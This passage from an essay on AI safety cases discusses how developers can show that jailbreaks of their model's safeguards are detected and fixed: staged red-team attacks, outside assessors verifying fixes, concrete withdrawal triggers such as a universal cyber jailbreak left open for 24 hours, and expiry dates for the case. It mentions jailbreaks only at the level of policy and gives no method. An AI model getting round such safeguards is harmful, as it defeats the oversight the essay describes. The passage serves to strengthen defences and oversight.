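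A developer can start fixing a bypass only after someone notices it, so the safety case also needs evidence that bypasses will be detected. The developer should report how many staged attacks it ran, what share it caught and how long it took to catch each one. Reviewers would also want to know whether the testers chose their own methods and how much of the service's traffic leaves no searchable record.

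Someone outside the company should verify the fixes, since AISI found the original jailbreak in GPT-5.5 but couldn't confirm the final safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they don't provide this verification.

Under the terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A reviewer of fixes would need at least the right to publish whether each one worked.

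Outside checks matter more because some insiders doubt their companies' judgment. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). He argued that the problem is culture as well as rules. A developer with a poor safety culture could appear to meet every deadline by recording a bypass as fixed before anyone had tried to break the fix.

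The conditions for withdrawal should be specific enough that two people reading the same evidence would reach the same decision. For example, a developer could commit to disabling exploit writing if a universal cyber jailbreak stays open for 24 hours, rather than saying only that it "will consider restricting access". It should also name the person who decides and warn business customers in their contracts that access may be withdrawn. Governments could usefully be as specific about their own requirements, because in June 2026 Hyperdimensional complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to show before releasing a powerful model.

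Finally, the case needs an expiry date, so that the developer has to show at regular intervals that its detection and repairs still work. Otherwise the case stays in force until somebody proves it wrong, and the developer has little reason to look for that proof. The period should be shorter than the time an unnoticed jailbreak would take to push the risk over the limit. That time was three months in Clymer and colleagues' simulation, but it could be days for a model that helps with fast cyberattacks.

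The developer should also specify what it will do if it misses the date. The natural choice is to return the model to settings that are safe enough without further fixes, such as blocking the most dangerous subjects for everyone except vetted users. If no such settings exist, the developer should take the model offline when the case expires.
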